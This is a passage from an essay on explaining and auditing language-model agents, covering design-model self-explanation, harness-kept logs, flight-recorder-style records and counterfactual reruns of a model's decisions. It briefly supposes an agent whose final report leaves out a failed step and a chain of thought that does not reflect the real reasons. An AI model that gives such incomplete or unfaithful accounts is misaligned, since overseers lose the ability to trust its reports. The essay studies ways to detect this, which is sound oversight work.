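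That rule is sound and would suit any language-model agent. But the simplest check tests only whether an entry with the right name exists. Lawton and colleagues argue that such a check cannot be hallucinated, but the entry itself can be. If the model fetched the speed of light and stored it as the denominator, the step would pass, and the trace would show a tidy chain of beliefs leading to a wrong answer. The language model also chooses which stored plan fits a new question, using one prompt that contains the whole library. The log could show which plan it chose, but not why.

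The system answered 5 of 53 test questions correctly (9.4%) in a single attempt and 7 (13.2%) when it could refine its plans over several rounds. Lawton and colleagues used a small model and blame the low scores mainly on unreliable web searches and poor use of tools. The scores are too low to show whether readable beliefs make a language-model agent more dependable.

### Agents that answer from a model of their own design

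Ashok Goel's group at Georgia Tech builds teaching software that answers questions about itself from a description of its own design, written in a format called Task-Method-Knowledge (TMK). *Explanation as Question Answering based on a Task Model* (2022) describes tasks as the why of a system, methods as the how and knowledge as the what. A method splits a task into subtasks with methods of their own, so the description looks like a goal tree.

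Sushri, Dass and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Cognitive and Generative AI for Self-explanation in Interactive AI Agents*, did this for VERA, a program in which students build and simulate models of ecosystems. The developers wrote the TMK description by hand from VERA's documentation. When a student asks a question, the language model GPT-3.5 classifies it. The software then finds the four passages of the description most similar to the question, and GPT-3.5 writes an answer from them. GPT-3.5 is instructed to use only the description and to say when the answer isn't there.

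The group tried 66 questions. The developer of the explanation component rated the answers for recall, precision and accuracy, and another scientist reviewed some of the ratings. Every answer got the top rating on every measure, except for one that scored medium for precision. Sushri and colleagues warn that their familiarity with the system may have biased the ratings.

The answers to all nine questions of the type "Why did my simulation give this particular output?" got top marks. A description of VERA's design can explain how simulations produce their outputs, but it has no information about this student's simulation, so the answer could be correct and helpful without giving the reason for the output. The description can also go out of date, because VERA doesn't use it when it runs.

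The group recognised this limit in SAMI, a program that introduces online students to each other. SAMI could answer only questions whose answers never changed, such as what kind of data it learns from (*Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, 2025). The researchers then added explanations of particular episodes, which ChatGPT helps to produce.

SAMI uses a language model to extract facts from students' posts, and the model sometimes gets them wrong. These errors are easy to correct because SAMI stores the facts in a database. In an example from *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a student writes about being an AI researcher in Atlanta who was born in Seoul, and SAMI records Seoul as the student's current location. When the student points out the mistake, SAMI finds the entry, changes it to Atlanta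 and explains step by step what it did. The program has served more than 11,000 users, who often asked for such changes. A user could not correct a wrong association in a network's weights this way.

Ivy, another of the group's programs, uses a language model and a TMK description to explain skills taught in a course on artificial intelligence. In *Improving Procedural Skill Explanations via Constrained Generation*, Dass, Bowlin and colleagues (2025) compared Ivy with GPT alone and with GPT given relevant documents. Constraining the model to the TMK structure consistently made its "how" and "why" explanations better structured.

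Writing these descriptions takes a lot of work, and the group now uses a language model to draft them from course materials under expert guidance. According to *Developing Models of Procedural Skills using an AI-assisted Text-to-Model Approach* (2026), this gave Ivy descriptions for a whole course for the first time, and 115 learners used them in spring 2026. But a language model's mistakes can now enter the descriptions that are supposed to keep the language model accurate, so their accuracy depends heavily on how carefully the experts check the drafts.

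*From Explanation to Diagnosis* (2026) identifies another limit, which is that Ivy can't tell one kind of procedural error from another because its descriptions contain the correct procedure but no incorrect beliefs. An agent that explained itself from a description of its correct design would have the same limit. It would explain its successes well, but its account of a malfunction would describe what should have happened.

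### Records that the model doesn't write

Language-model agents act through ordinary software, which passes text to the model, reads the commands in its output and carries them out. This software can keep its own log, whatever the model writes. For the new SAM, the log might contain:

```
17:02:11  sent to model     options: bus, walk   (bicycle not available)
17:02:14  model wrote       "The bus is faster than walking and speed matters most..."
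17:02:14  model wrote       command: buy bus ticket
17:02:15  software did      bought ticket
```

The labels separate two kinds of evidence: the last line shows that SAM bought a ticket, while the second shows only that the network produced a sentence about speed. With such a log, an overseer can see what the agent did and what text it had to work from, and can compare its final report with what happened. If the report left out a missing file, the log would still show the failed attempt to open it.

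The log would not show which part of the prompt led to the command. The log of an assistant that handles an office's correspondence would also contain copies of everyone's messages, so the company would have to protect it as carefully as the messages. Long tasks produce more records than anyone will read, and whoever searches them has to know what to look for.

IEEE, the engineers' association, has since published the final version of the transparency standard that Winfield and colleagues described in draft (IEEE 7001-2021). SAM's log would probably meet level 3 of the draft's requirements for accident investigators, but level 4 also requires the reasons for the agent's decisions. A developer could most easily meet level 4 with a language model by saving its chain of thought. An investigator would then have a complete set of reasons, but any of them might fail a hint test. For such agents,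 the standard would work better if it also required developers to explain how they had established that the recorded reasons were the real ones.

In a 2017 paper, Winfield and Marina Jirotka had earlier proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously record sensor data and relevant internal data for use after an accident. The equivalent for a language-model agent would have to record the exact prompt, the model's settings, the results of every command, and the model's version, without which nobody could repeat the decision later.

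The comparison with aircraft also raises the question of who keeps the recorder. The developers of Full Spectrum Command removed the explanations that had shown their soldiers departing from doctrine. A company that controls the only copy of its agent's log could remove entries in the same way.

### Rerunning a language model's decision

Debrief's method of rerunning a decision with one fact removed also works well for language models, because it never required anyone to read the pilot's rules. A tester takes the logged prompt, changes one thing and runs the model again. For SAM, the obvious change is to list walking before the bus.

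Debrief could rely on a single rerun, but a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the tester has to compare how often each choice occurs. Suppose SAM buys a bus ticket in 90% of runs when the bus comes first and 60% when walking comes first. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, about 32 runs of each version would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the figures were 60% and 50%, the tester would need nearly 400 runs of each. Testing 40 parts of a prompt for effects that small would take about 16,000 runs, which might be reasonable after an accident but not for every routine decision.

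The tester also has to disconnect the model from the world, as Johnson did with the pilot's controls. Otherwise, each rerun would buy another ticket. This requires simulating every service the agent uses, and for a long task, the simulation has to respond plausibly to commands the agent never gave in the original run. Removing one factor at a time will also miss a reason whenever another reason would have been enough to produce the same action, as it did with the firefighter in the basement.

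In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) present AXIS, a system in which a language model runs the experiments and explains the behaviour of simulated cars. In one example, a user asks why a car changed lanes. The language model requests a rerun of the simulation without a second car that had been merging into the first car's path, and the first car stays in its lane. After several such requests, the language model explains that the second car had blocked the lane and slowed the first one down.

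AXIS takes its idea of a good cause from research on how people explain events. If a drunk driver hits a tree, people are more likely to blame the alcohol than the tree, because in similar situations a sober driver wouldn't crash, but a drunk one would crash even without that tree. This way of choosing causes could also help explain the firefighter's action. Across simulated fires where the order and the possible victim are each present only some of the time, removing either one would often change what the firefighter did.

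Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten driving scenarios with five language models. It raised ratings of the explanations' correctness by at least 7.7% with every model. For four of the models, it also improved predictions of a car's goal by 23%. Another language model did both the rating and the predicting, so the results don't show how much the explanations would help people. AXIS also needs a simulator that reproduces how the cars behave, and errors in the simulator can make its answers wrong. A language model writes the final explanation and could describe the experiments incorrectly. Saving the requests and results would let someone check the explanation against them.

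### An explainer separate from the agent

VISTA's designers kept the explainer out of the simulated pilot partly to avoid slowing the pilot down. With a language-model agent, a better reason to keep the explainer separate is that the agent's own account may share whatever fault produced the action. A separate program can work from the system's log and the results of reruns without giving the agent's account special weight.

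Such an explainer could be another language model, required to cite a log entry in every sentence. Software could then check that the entry exists. This would stop the explainer from describing actions the agent never took, but not from citing a real entry that had no influence on the decision. Two models from the same developer may also make the same mistakes, and running a second model over everything the first one does adds considerably to the cost.

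An explainer that saw only SAM's log would have to guess at the reason, and would probably settle on speed, because the log contains a sentence about speed and that explanation makes sense. If it also saw the reruns, it could report that SAM bought a bus ticket in 29 of 32 runs with the bus listed first and in 19 of 32 with walking listed first, and that SAM never mentioned the order in its reasoning. It could give that answer only if a person or program had thought to change the order of the list.
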